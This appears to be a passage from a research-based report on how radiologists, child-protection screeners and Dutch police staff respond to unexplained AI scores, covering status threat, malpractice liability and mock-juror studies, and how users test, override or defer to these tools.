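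A radiologist with several vacancies to choose from has little reason to ignore a tool for fear of unemployment this year, but she may still fear for the job she will have in ten years. Beger, who works for the scanner manufacturer GE HealthCare, and two radiologists each wrote a job description for 2035, and two of the three expected fewer radiologists. In the gloomiest version, by Christoph Agten, a large group of radiologists works remotely, checks AI reports all day and earns slightly more than a trainee. Like the loan consultants, they would still have jobs but would no longer do most of what they trained for.

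Interviews with radiologists who use AI suggest less concern about status. Seven radiologists from the Stockholm screening trial, for example, did not think that AI undermined their profession. Researchers have studied radiographers less. *R-AI-diographers*, a British study, reports that earlier surveys found them optimistic about AI but lacking technical confidence, and that few researchers had examined how AI affects their professional identity.

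### Does status threat fit what doctors do?

Differences in task, evidence and time explain the behavior of radiologists at Urbanside better than differences in pride do. They gave the most thought to the lung tool, which helped with a demanding search, and set aside the bone-age tool's results, although they considered that task easy. Status threat should have led them to do nearly the opposite and defend the work they were proudest of. Attitudes to AI were positive in all three departments, and in the later paper senior and junior radiologists used the tools alike.

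The status explanation also implies that doctors should resist an accurate tool more than a poor one. But the radiologists who used the pulmonary embolism software, whose flags were usually right, rejected fewer of them over the years, and in Brisbane Naicker and colleagues traced the loss of trust to the tool's performance. Doctors may get used to a threat to their status, but then the threat would matter mainly in the first months and would not explain why clinicians abandon a tool after a year.

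Much of the evidence for status threat comes from surveys of what people intend to do. In *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals' Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 201 psychology professionals in Britain's National Health Service about generative AI. Those who found AI more useful were much more willing to adopt it (a standardized coefficient of about 0.7), and those who felt more threatened were somewhat less willing (about −0.2). Usefulness, ease of use and colleagues' influence together accounted for 78.3% of the variation in intention to adopt AI. Adding a measure of threat raised this to 78.7%.

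The same factors accounted for only about 45% of the variation in how often people said they used AI with patients. This is partly because people were told to assume they had access and permission when they answered the questions about intention, which many lacked in practice. Stated intentions also don't reflect the conditions of an actual decision, when a doctor has a particular patient, a particular result and little time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Their attitudes to AI and their opinion of its reliability did not affect how much the error influenced them.

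Status threat explains when and where doctors use AI more convincingly than it explains why they reject a particular result. A doctor who expects colleagues to think less of her for using a chatbot may consult it only in private, or say that she used it only to check. A specialty that fears losing work to others may oppose giving them its tools. Students may choose a different career. But when a radiologist dismisses a mark that an AI tool has put on a scar, the result is wrong and she is usually alone, so she need not be defending her status.

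### When managers mistake a complaint for resistance

Doctors who resist diagnostic AI may feel threatened by it or may be right to doubt it, and the word "resistance" can cover both. The Sherlock survey scored participants as resistant if they did not want the system to change their decisions, whether they feared for their rank or doubted the advice. Doubt would have been reasonable, because Sherlock was based on Watson, which Yang and colleagues note had an inconsistent effect on patient care. Some of the psychology professionals who avoided AI feared that it would erode their clinical skills. Pye and colleagues classed this as a threat to identity but acknowledge that it may be a fair judgement of a real risk.

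Managers have reasons to prefer the explanation that doctors ignore a tool out of pride, because the hospital can then send the doctors on a course. If doctors ignore it because most of its marks are wrong, someone has to confront the vendor or admit that buying it was a mistake.

Usage records alone do not show whether doctors reject a tool's results because it threatens their status. The bank's supplier could see when a consultant changed an entry after a rejection, but some consultants had only corrected a typing error, so it intervened only when it found many changes in one branch. A hospital can learn more, because it can often find out later whether the doctor or the tool was right. It could compare a sample of the results that doctors rejected with biopsies and later scans. If nearly all the rejected results were wrong, the complaint was justified. If many were right, the doctors may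 have felt threatened, but they may also have been in a hurry or unable to see what the tool had detected.

To isolate the effect of reputation, the hospital would have to vary who can see that a doctor used the tool, as in the experiment with other workers. It could show colleagues each doctor's use of the AI in some departments and keep it private in others. If doctors opened more results, or accepted more correct ones, when colleagues couldn't see their use, concern for their reputation would be part of the reason.

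## Who is held responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong?

A doctor who overrules an AI tool may worry more about what a court will think than about what her colleagues will. If the patient comes to harm, her name is on the report, and the tool's result may still be in the record. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019), the anthropologist who observed Duke's sepsis nurses, argues that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the failure. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses it for a person who takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology.

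### A reactor and an airliner

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed but jammed open, so more water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe, and the designers had not given the operators the reading they needed.

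Her second example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so it handed control to the pilots and switched off the protections that normally prevent a stall. One pilot raised the nose. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever he lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus had already begun to replace the faulty type of sensor.

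Software controls most of a modern flight, but American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a crash results from how the pilot and autopilot interact, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians could not have known, and blame fell on the software and its manufacturer. Elish adds that the Therac-25 accidents became public only after months of inquiry, whereas the press judged the Three Mile Island operators within weeks.

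Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, though she expects those perceptions to influence liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, divided fault in two scenarios among a victim, the AI's user, the organization that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About a third gave some blame to the AI. When the researchers explained that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, that blame often moved to the user, as Elish would predict, but also to the victim.

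### How far the term fits a doctor

Like the pilot, a doctor has the final say under the rules and cannot see how the software reached its result. But most doctors have more control than the people in Elish's examples. A radiologist has minutes or hours to decide, and can open earlier scans or ask a colleague. She also has the same images as the software, while the Three Mile Island operators lacked the instrument reading they needed. If she misses a bleed that most radiologists would have seen, the blame belongs with her.

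The term fits better when other people's decisions have left the doctor without the time or evidence to check. A breast radiologist who reads 100 mammograms a day with a tool whose marks are right one time in 19 will dismiss most of the marks. The vendor and the hospital chose the threshold and the workload, but if one dismissed mark was a cancer, the patient's lawyer will probably start with her reading. A doctor who receives a high sepsis score for a patient with a normal chart is in a similar position.

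Opacity also makes it harder for a doctor to defend herself in court. She cannot explain what was wrong with the tool's reasoning, because she never saw it. She can only give her own reasons for rejecting the result, and she will have those only if she examined the result. The checks that Urbanside's chest radiologists made before overruling their tool would give them such reasons.

### The four cases in malpractice law

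A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. A wrong diagnosis is not enough, since competent doctors also make mistakes.

| AI result | Doctor's response | Example | What a court would ask |
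|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | The tool flags a brain bleed and she confirms it | Normally nothing, because no error has injured the patient |
| Right | Overrules | The tool flags a bleed and she reports none | Would a competent radiologist have seen the bleed, especially after a warning? |
| Wrong | Follows | The tool finds no bleed and she agrees | Would a competent radiologist have seen it without help? Was the tool defective? |
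| Wrong | Overrules | The tool flags a harmless shadow and she rejects it | Normally nothing, because her diagnosis was correct |

A doctor who accepts a correct AI result without looking at the scan faces no claim, because her carelessness did no harm. Lawsuits arise when she overrules a correct result or follows a wrong one. In the first case, the result is evidence against her. In the second, she cannot simply blame the software, but its error may suggest that the bleed was hard to see.

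Courts have offered little direct guidance. A 2019 analysis by Price, Gerke and Cohen, summarized in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, found essentially no case law on medical AI. Later legal scholarship has also had to reason from general malpractice law. Price and colleagues worked through eight scenarios, which varied by whether the AI recommends standard treatment, whether it is right, and whether the doctor follows its advice. They concluded that doctors face liability only if they depart from the standard of care and injure the patient.

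Only two of the eight scenarios meet both conditions. The doctor either rejects the AI's correct recommendation of standard treatment or follows its wrong recommendation of something else. The legally safest use of AI is therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which, as Price and colleagues point out, wastes much of what it could add. HealthExec quotes them as expecting that reliance on AI will become a defence for departing from standard care well before courts penalise doctors for rejecting its advice.

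That analysis only partly applies to diagnosis. A guideline may name the standard drug for a disease, but no document gives the correct reading of a particular scan. So expert witnesses have to say whether a careful radiologist would have seen the abnormality, and jurors decide whom to believe.

Following common practice does not always protect a doctor. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed their profession's custom and not tested a woman under 40 for glaucoma. The Supreme Court of Washington State found them negligent anyway, because the test was simple and harmless. Other courts have rarely followed the decision, but a patient could use the same argument against a radiologist who never opened a readily available AI result. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) warns that doctors could become liable for ignoring AI once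 it is part of the standard of care. Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that using AI as a confirmatory tool was still the safest course, but that jurors might come to see reliance on it as reasonable.

### What mock jurors decide

Most malpractice cases end in private settlements, so researchers have studied hypothetical ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. The participants read about two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient was treated late and died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. The radiologist used no AI, an AI that also missed the abnormality, or an AI that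 found it, and some versions gave the AI's error rate.

| Version of the brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the case. People were slightly less likely to hold her responsible when the AI missed it too, and much more likely to when the AI found it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right, and that they sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they know its error rate.

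Error rates matter because a trial shows jurors an unusual sample of the tool's results. If one in 19 of the tool's marks is right, a radiologist correctly dismisses 18 marks for each one that could lead to a lawsuit, but the jury hears only about that one. A defence lawyer can give jurors a much better idea of the decision the radiologist faced by describing the other 18, but this requires reliable figures for the tool in that hospital, which few hospitals have.

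Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a March 2026 study by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version she read the scan only after the AI flagged it, and in the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI result. Nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

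The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist who used no AI, so reading twice may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments with different participants. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether reading twice helps when the AI misses the abnormality. In all these experiments, participants decided alone after reading a short text, without hearing from opposing lawyers, expert witnesses or other jurors.

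An earlier study, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected nonstandard advice, and so gave standard care, gained no similar protection. This differs from the legal analysis by Price and colleagues, in which standard care protects the doctor whatever the AI recommends.

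American jurors tend to be harsher on doctors who reject an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* notes that it was unknown whether the same holds in countries where court-appointed experts carry more weight than lay jurors. If experts judge doctors by professional standards while jurors judge them by whether they disagreed with a computer, the same decision could be legally riskier in one system than in the other.

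### What clinicians fear from the record

Doctors worry about both the diagnosis and what the software will record. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an imagined AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. They showed the physicians a mock hospital record screen with several kinds of explanation and asked them to think aloud about a patient.

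The physicians compared the tool with the safety warnings that appear when they prescribe dangerous drugs. A doctor has to click to confirm that she has reviewed such a warning, and the click becomes part of the medical record. The physicians did not know whether opening an AI recommendation, or its explanation, would count in the same way. Some said this uncertainty would lead them to avoid the information altogether, since a lawyer might accuse them of having seen an explanation and ignored it.

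The physicians had similar doubts about the buttons for reporting errors. One wanted to correct the tool's advice for certain patients but did not know what would happen if she ticked the box and a lawsuit followed. Another would enter only text copied from the medical notes, because "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's." A third would email the medical director instead. If many doctors behave this way, developers will not hear about the mistakes that users notice.

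Almost all the physicians wanted to keep consulting colleagues about difficult cases and recording their advice, even when they agreed with the AI. A note that a specialist approved the prescription shows that the doctor followed accepted practice, but the physicians doubted that a note about the AI would. One had testified in a case where a doctor followed a colleague's advice against the guidelines and was still liable for the harm. All but one said they would form their own view and check the guidelines before looking at the AI's recommendation, which is similar to how the radiologists at Urbanside worked. But the tool they were discussing was hypothetical, and people may be more careful in an interview than at the end of a shift.

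*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), which appears to use ten of the same interviews, reports that all ten physicians feared that relying on AI without thinking could amount to negligence. Other professionals also worry about disagreeing with AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors were wary of the legal risk if their assessment of a psychiatric patient did not match the AI's. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the consequences of not following a recommendation, while two thought AI could protect them by documenting the reasons for a decision.

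Some doctors expect to order extra tests because they fear being blamed. A British general practitioner quoted in *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that a patient would sue "for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". A language model can easily add another possible disease to its list, but the doctor has to decide whether to investigate it. In Brisbane, one consultant believed that every mark on the screen needed a comment, which similarly led to extra comments in reports.

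### Liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies Elish's idea to British hospitals. A clinician becomes a liability sink if she absorbs the legal consequences of an AI's advice although she had no part in how the AI reached it. These tools usually let her either accept the recommendation or replace it with her own decision. NHS England's guidance requires a professional to make the final decision and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

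Lawton and colleagues explain why patients' lawyers are likely to pursue the clinician. To win against a manufacturer, they have to find a defect in a complicated system and prove that it caused the harm, which takes expensive experts. A negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence, and because the hospital is responsible for its employees' negligence, the patient can also expect payment. A clinician who loses can in principle ask the software company to contribute, but she would have the same difficulty proving her case, and the company may have excluded such claims by contract.

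In the English case *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), which Lawton and colleagues cite, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery and asked a senior registrar to check. The registrar missed the mistake, and the Court of Appeal found the registrar negligent but not the junior doctor. A doctor who relies on an AI cannot pass responsibility to it in this way, because a court cannot find software negligent.

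The harm to clinicians is partly psychological. Lawton and colleagues point out that doctors involved in serious errors can suffer depression and anxiety, and that many cope by learning from what went wrong. A doctor who cannot find out why the AI erred may learn only to stop using it. Lawton and colleagues propose remedies including insurance that pools the risk between clinicians and developers, and tools that predict the results of several treatments instead of recommending one.

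There are good reasons to leave final responsibility with the doctor. A patient who has been harmed needs someone who can answer questions and whose employer can pay. Elish herself considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. A doctor who answers for the diagnosis also has a strong claim to overrule the tool, whereas the loan consultants in Germany lost their say over the decision and, with it, most of their role. According to another Medical Economics (2025) article, 18 American and European surgeons in focus groups generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible even when they used AI.

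Radiologists are less united. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The case for final responsibility justifies holding the doctor responsible for her own examination of the patient or scan, but not for a defect that no examination could have revealed. Lawton and colleagues accept that clinicians should be comfortable with liability for decisions they really understand and control. The practical question is whether the law makes it feasible to claim against the manufacturer for other errors.

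### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for patients to claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective AI tool. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product even when it comes without hardware. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the patient has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor's mistake contributed to the harm.

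These rules address several of Lawton and colleagues' complaints, but only for newer products, and they leave doctors' own liability to national law. A patient must still show that the tool was defective, not just that it was wrong, since a screening tool with 90% sensitivity misses one cancer in ten even when it works as advertised. Instructions that tell the doctor to review the whole scan may also help a manufacturer argue that the tool was safe for its intended use. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

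The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay alert to automation bias and override their results. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties could help a doctor show that her hospital had not given her the means to check a tool. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

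The EU changes do not apply in England, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still governs product claims. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Act appears not to cover software delivered without hardware, and that under it courts judge a product as it was when supplied, so later updates do not count.

In the United States, state law still mainly governs malpractice. FDA authorization allows a company to sell a tool but does not settle who pays for its errors. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue the maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) pathway, as almost all AI devices have been. It later blocked most such suits over devices that had passed the FDA's stricter review. Patients can therefore usually sue the maker of a diagnostic AI tool, but they may have to persuade a court that software is a product, and the maker can argue that it had to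 warn only the doctor.

Some states have written the doctor's role into law. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Such a rule protects patients from unchecked output, but it also makes the doctor's review the obvious thing to blame if something goes wrong.

### Does blame make experts probe or agree?

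The mock-juror results suggest how fear of a lawsuit could change a radiologist's response to a flag. Suppose that she has looked at the place and thinks the tool is probably wrong. She recalls the patient if the expected cost of a missed disease exceeds the cost of a recall:

chance that the flag is right × chance of losing in court × cost of losing > cost of a recall

If a radiologist would lose 56% of lawsuits over a missed diagnosis without an AI flag and 75% with one, the flag lowers by a quarter the chance of disease at which she orders more tests, for instance from 4% to 3%. If recording a second look cuts her chance of losing to 53%, the threshold returns to about 4%. Doctors do not calculate like this, and few missed diagnoses reach a jury. But the example shows that blame can encourage radiologists either to agree with the flag or to take a second look and record it, since both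 protect them.

Doctors often find it easier to agree with an AI tool than to disagree, because much of the harm from wrongly agreeing falls on the patient. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have reasons not to disagree with AI, since a wrong disagreement "will be used against you". When they accept a false flag, patients undergo unnecessary tests and worry about the results. English radiographers who suspected that a flag was false tended to go along with it for a similar reason. A hospital that wants doctors to question the AI should give them time for a second reading and record that it took place, although doctors can also get that record by clicking through without really doing one.

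Fear of blame does the least to make radiologists check an AI tool's result when the tool finds nothing. Jurors were a little more lenient towards a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed than towards one who missed it working alone. They were much more lenient towards the first radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. A radiologist therefore has no extra legal reason to doubt an all-clear, even though a disease that both she and the tool miss is the hardest to discover.

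Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that accountability can make people more careful. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that students in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. The students had to justify their performance, but no jury later compared it with the computer's advice.

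Comparing countries might help show whether lawsuits encourage radiologists to agree with AI. Sweden compensates patients for avoidable injuries through insurance, without requiring them to prove a doctor negligent, and radiologists in Stockholm recalled fewer than 5% of women whom only the AI had flagged. American radiologists accepted most of their embolism tool's flags. The difference fits that idea, but the embolism flags were also correct far more often. A fair test would give radiologists in both countries the same scans and flags, and record whether they accepted each flag and how long they looked at it.

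## Do other professions treat unexplained AI in the same way?

Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, worry about being blamed for disagreeing with an unexplained result, as radiologists do, but they also test their tool in ways that the radiologists at Urbanside did not. When a teacher or relative calls their hotline to report child abuse or neglect, a call screener records the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides.

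Since August 2016 both have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. In its first version, one model estimated the chance that the county would place a child outside the home, and another estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The models used records of everyone named in the report, including past contact with child welfare, the courts and mental health services. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed only the highest score across both models and all the children. If the placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor could approve a decision not to investigate. Staff could not see what had produced the score.

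The tool was still in use in May 2024. Allegheny County DHS (2024), which runs the hotline, said then that the tool supported call screeners, who always kept their discretion. The department wanted it to reduce both missed dangers and needless investigations.

### Testing the score by changing the case

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in a county that uses an AI scoring tool. Most of them knew very little about how the tool worked, although it had been in use for about five years, and one call screener asked the interviewer which facts it used. The county publishes documents about the model but deliberately told its staff little, because the designers feared that staff would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted.

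The staff experimented instead. They bet on what a score would be before they ran the tool. They discussed surprising scores in their open office, although the rules assigned each case to one call screener and one supervisor. They also ran the tool on the same case with and without a particular relative and compared the scores. Radiologists cannot run this kind of test by removing a rib from a scan to see whether the circle disappears.

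This method gave staff a rough explanation that was sometimes wrong. Removing a relative changes several inputs at once, so the comparison shows how much that person affects the score but not why. Staff believed that more people in a report meant a higher score. That was true of parents and alleged abusers, but additional children lowered the score. One call screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added new ones to an old case and watched it rise. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Such surprises led some staff to consider the tool unreliable.

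Staff had better reasons for their judgments when they checked the score against what they knew of the family. In one case they attributed a high score mainly to the father's record, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score did not account for, and staff sent the case for investigation. They also discounted high scores that seemed to come from separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. These checks resemble the interrogation practices of Urbanside's chest radiologists. They are even closer to how French radiologists used a patient's history when a tool mistook a scar for cancer.

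Call screeners found scores in the middle of the range, from about 10 to 14, hardest to use and generally disregarded them. A screener who sees a 19 at least knows to look for something serious, but a 12 without reasons gives her no idea what to look for. Several workers said they could better judge when to trust the score if they knew more about it.

### Pressure to agree

Any radiologist at Urbanside could dismiss a mark without telling anyone, but in Allegheny County a supervisor who overrides a mandatory result has to write down the reason. The designers intended this to make staff reflect, but staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some had received replies that only explained why the score was right. They also knew that analysts met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the tool, and believed that too many overrides would count against them.

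Some therefore agreed with scores they thought were wrong. One call screener said the tool had never changed a recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same person switch from not investigating to investigating after seeing a high score, even though it was below the mandatory level. Interviews may therefore understate a tool's influence, including interviews with radiologists who describe themselves as independent of their tools.

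Supervisors also came under pressure from caseworkers, who visit the families and complained about investigations that seemed pointless. Caseworkers did not see the score, so a supervisor who had reluctantly followed it could not easily explain the decision to them. Over the years, staff in Allegheny County discussed the tool's mistakes less often and thought they had become less likely to disagree with it, at least partly out of resignation. Radiologists who used the embolism tool also rejected fewer flags over time, but the researchers could not establish why.

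### When a fault produced wrong scores

An earlier technical fault let researchers measure how staff responded to errors. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool sometimes calculated its score as if parts of a family's history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They analysed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

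| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, both before and after the tool arrived | About 45% |
| Recalculated score mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated score mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory", but the recalculated score was not | 57% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, which was right or too high | About 30% |

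Staff overrode about a third of the mandatory results, and 43% of those that were mandatory only because of the fault. They investigated families whose scores were too low about twice as often as other families with the same displayed score. These decisions look sound in hindsight, because among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

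Staff could have done this without noticing the fault. A call screener who ignored the score and simply read the family's records would also have investigated high-risk families. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the share of high-risk reports that staff investigated did rise from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. But among reports with a mandatory recalculated score, that share was about the same whether the screen showed a high number or a very low one, so the displayed number cannot easily account for the whole rise. The tool's arrival may have made staff read the records more carefully, or something else may have changed in the same month. Large errors were uncommon, so the figures for reports with very low displayed scores are less certain.

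De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest three reasons for the good results. Staff could still open the original records, which were correct; they had time to do so; and they had learned to make these decisions before the score was introduced. The researchers could not test these reasons separately. Newer staff may do worse, and four of the nine call screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues met said they had never done the job without the tool.

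An explanation could have helped or hurt. If the screen had listed the facts behind each score, someone might have noticed a zero where a family had a long history. But staff might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, and then the false zero would have misled them through both the score and the list.

Staff judgement also affected which families were investigated. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of a companion study, reports that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's scores, whether or not they intended to. One worker disregarded a prison sentence from ten years earlier. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced and found no significant change in disparities. Both findings can be true, because even if the tool's scores have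 larger disparities than workers' decisions, the outcome need not change if workers correct for them.

### Crime predictions in the Netherlands

At a Dutch police station, one group questioned the AI's predictions and a different group acted on them. Waardenburg's doctoral thesis, *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), describes 31 months of fieldwork there, from October 2016 to April 2019, with 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. The study also appeared as a journal article, *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, co-written with Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva.

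The software, called the Crime Anticipation System, divided the country into small squares and predicted where and when crimes such as burglary were most likely in the coming week. It used 47 variables, including house prices and the time since the last burglary. A map showed the riskiest squares in colour, with no explanation of why they were risky. Police managers, who decide where to send patrols, never really looked at the map. They left it to intelligence officers, who were office staff and had until then looked up facts in police databases.

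At first the intelligence officers only copied the predictions into a document, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times a week. Managers found the lists too long and wanted to know the causes. The officers asked the data scientists who had built the system for a tool that would show why a square turned red. The data scientists gave them the list of variables but said it was hard to show how the algorithm reached its predictions, and that its calculations probably went beyond human reasoning.

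That answer is questionable, because the system used logistic regression, the same kind of formula as Epic's first sepsis model, with one weight for each variable. Multiplying each variable by its weight gives its contribution to a square's score, and a short program could list the three largest. The list would not show what causes burglaries, and correlated variables can share their influence in misleading ways. But one intelligence officer said that even a top three would have helped. Much of the opacity came from how the police had organized the work. The data scientists were in another building and rarely had contact with the people who used their results.

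The intelligence officers looked at the police reports and noticed that a burglary reported as having happened between 8:00 and 18:00, while the owners were out, seemed to count as an 8:00 burglary. That would explain why the system predicted so many in the morning. The data scientists defended their method. When an officer wrote that the system predicted car break-ins where cars were not allowed, a data scientist insisted that the place was a parking area.

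The officers also talked to patrol officers about the neighbourhoods and learned what managers wanted. They cut the average list of 28 time slots and 56 places to five slots and two places, and dropped burglary predictions for areas with no burglary in the previous week. They added details such as outdated locks, and sometimes the names of suspects, although the developers had kept data on individuals out of the system to prevent profiling.

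The intelligence officers eventually replaced the predictions. They had an Excel-based tool made that sorted past reports and calculated likely times in a way they could follow, and they based their advice on it and their own judgement. One officer said that they no longer referred to the Crime Anticipation System. The officers gave managers a single slide of advice that did not mention its source, and the managers usually followed it without noticing the change. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, another paper on intelligence officers and predictive policing, reports that police officers came to believe more in the objectivity of algorithms, even though the recommendations they received were largely subjective.

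Burglaries fell by 47% in a year, and managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that criminals may have moved to other crimes, such as cybercrime. The fall isn't evidence for the intelligence officers' judgement either, because the study includes no comparison with a station that followed the original predictions.

### Bankers and recruiters

For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years observing four groups in one investment bank who used software to prepare financial analyses. She studied black boxing, her term for knowledge workers trusting a tool without understanding how it works, and found that the groups checked their analyses in two distinct ways. Like the three departments at Urbanside, the groups shared an employer but treated their software differently, so belonging to a profession does not determine whether people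 examine a tool. Unlike the German loan consultants, the bankers used software that had not taken over the decision itself.

In hiring, the questioning began while the tool was still being built. *When the Machine Meets the Expert*, by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, draws on two years of fieldwork with the developers of a machine learning system for choosing job candidates at a large international organization. The developers had wanted to get the hiring experts "out the loop" but ended up combining machine learning with expert knowledge. According to VU Amsterdam's summary of the paper, they went back and forth between excluding that knowledge and including it. Urbanside's managers, by contrast, discovered what the experts knew and the labels left out only after the vendors had finished their tools. At the Dutch police, the data scientists rejected the users' suggestions.

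These studies ended with their fieldwork, so they don't show whether the bank, the employer or the Dutch police still use the software. A more recent project with social service practitioners, *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), used participatory design, in which future users help to shape a tool. This is a good way to learn what practitioners want from AI, but it shows little about how they would treat an unexplained score on a busy day.

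### Four features compared with radiology

| | Independent evidence | Time | Feedback on outcomes | Someone who interprets the tool | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiologists at Urbanside | CT slices, earlier scans | Heavy workload, but they spent extra minutes | Seldom | No | Re-examine the spot |
| Breast radiologists at Urbanside | Eight images, earlier mammograms, records | Under three minutes per patient | Seldom | No | Glance and dismiss |
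| Child protection staff | The caller's account, family records | About six minutes per supervisor's decision | Partial, such as caseworkers' complaints | No, though colleagues discuss scores | Weigh against the case, sometimes give in |
| Dutch intelligence officers | Police reports, patrol officers | A weekly report | Crime figures, which have many causes | They are the interpreters | Investigate, then replace |
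| Dutch police managers | Available, but little used | A short slot in a meeting | Crime figures, which have many causes | Yes | Follow the advice |

The six-minute figure is only a rough guide because it comes from 14 decisions that two supervisors made during an hour and a half of observation.

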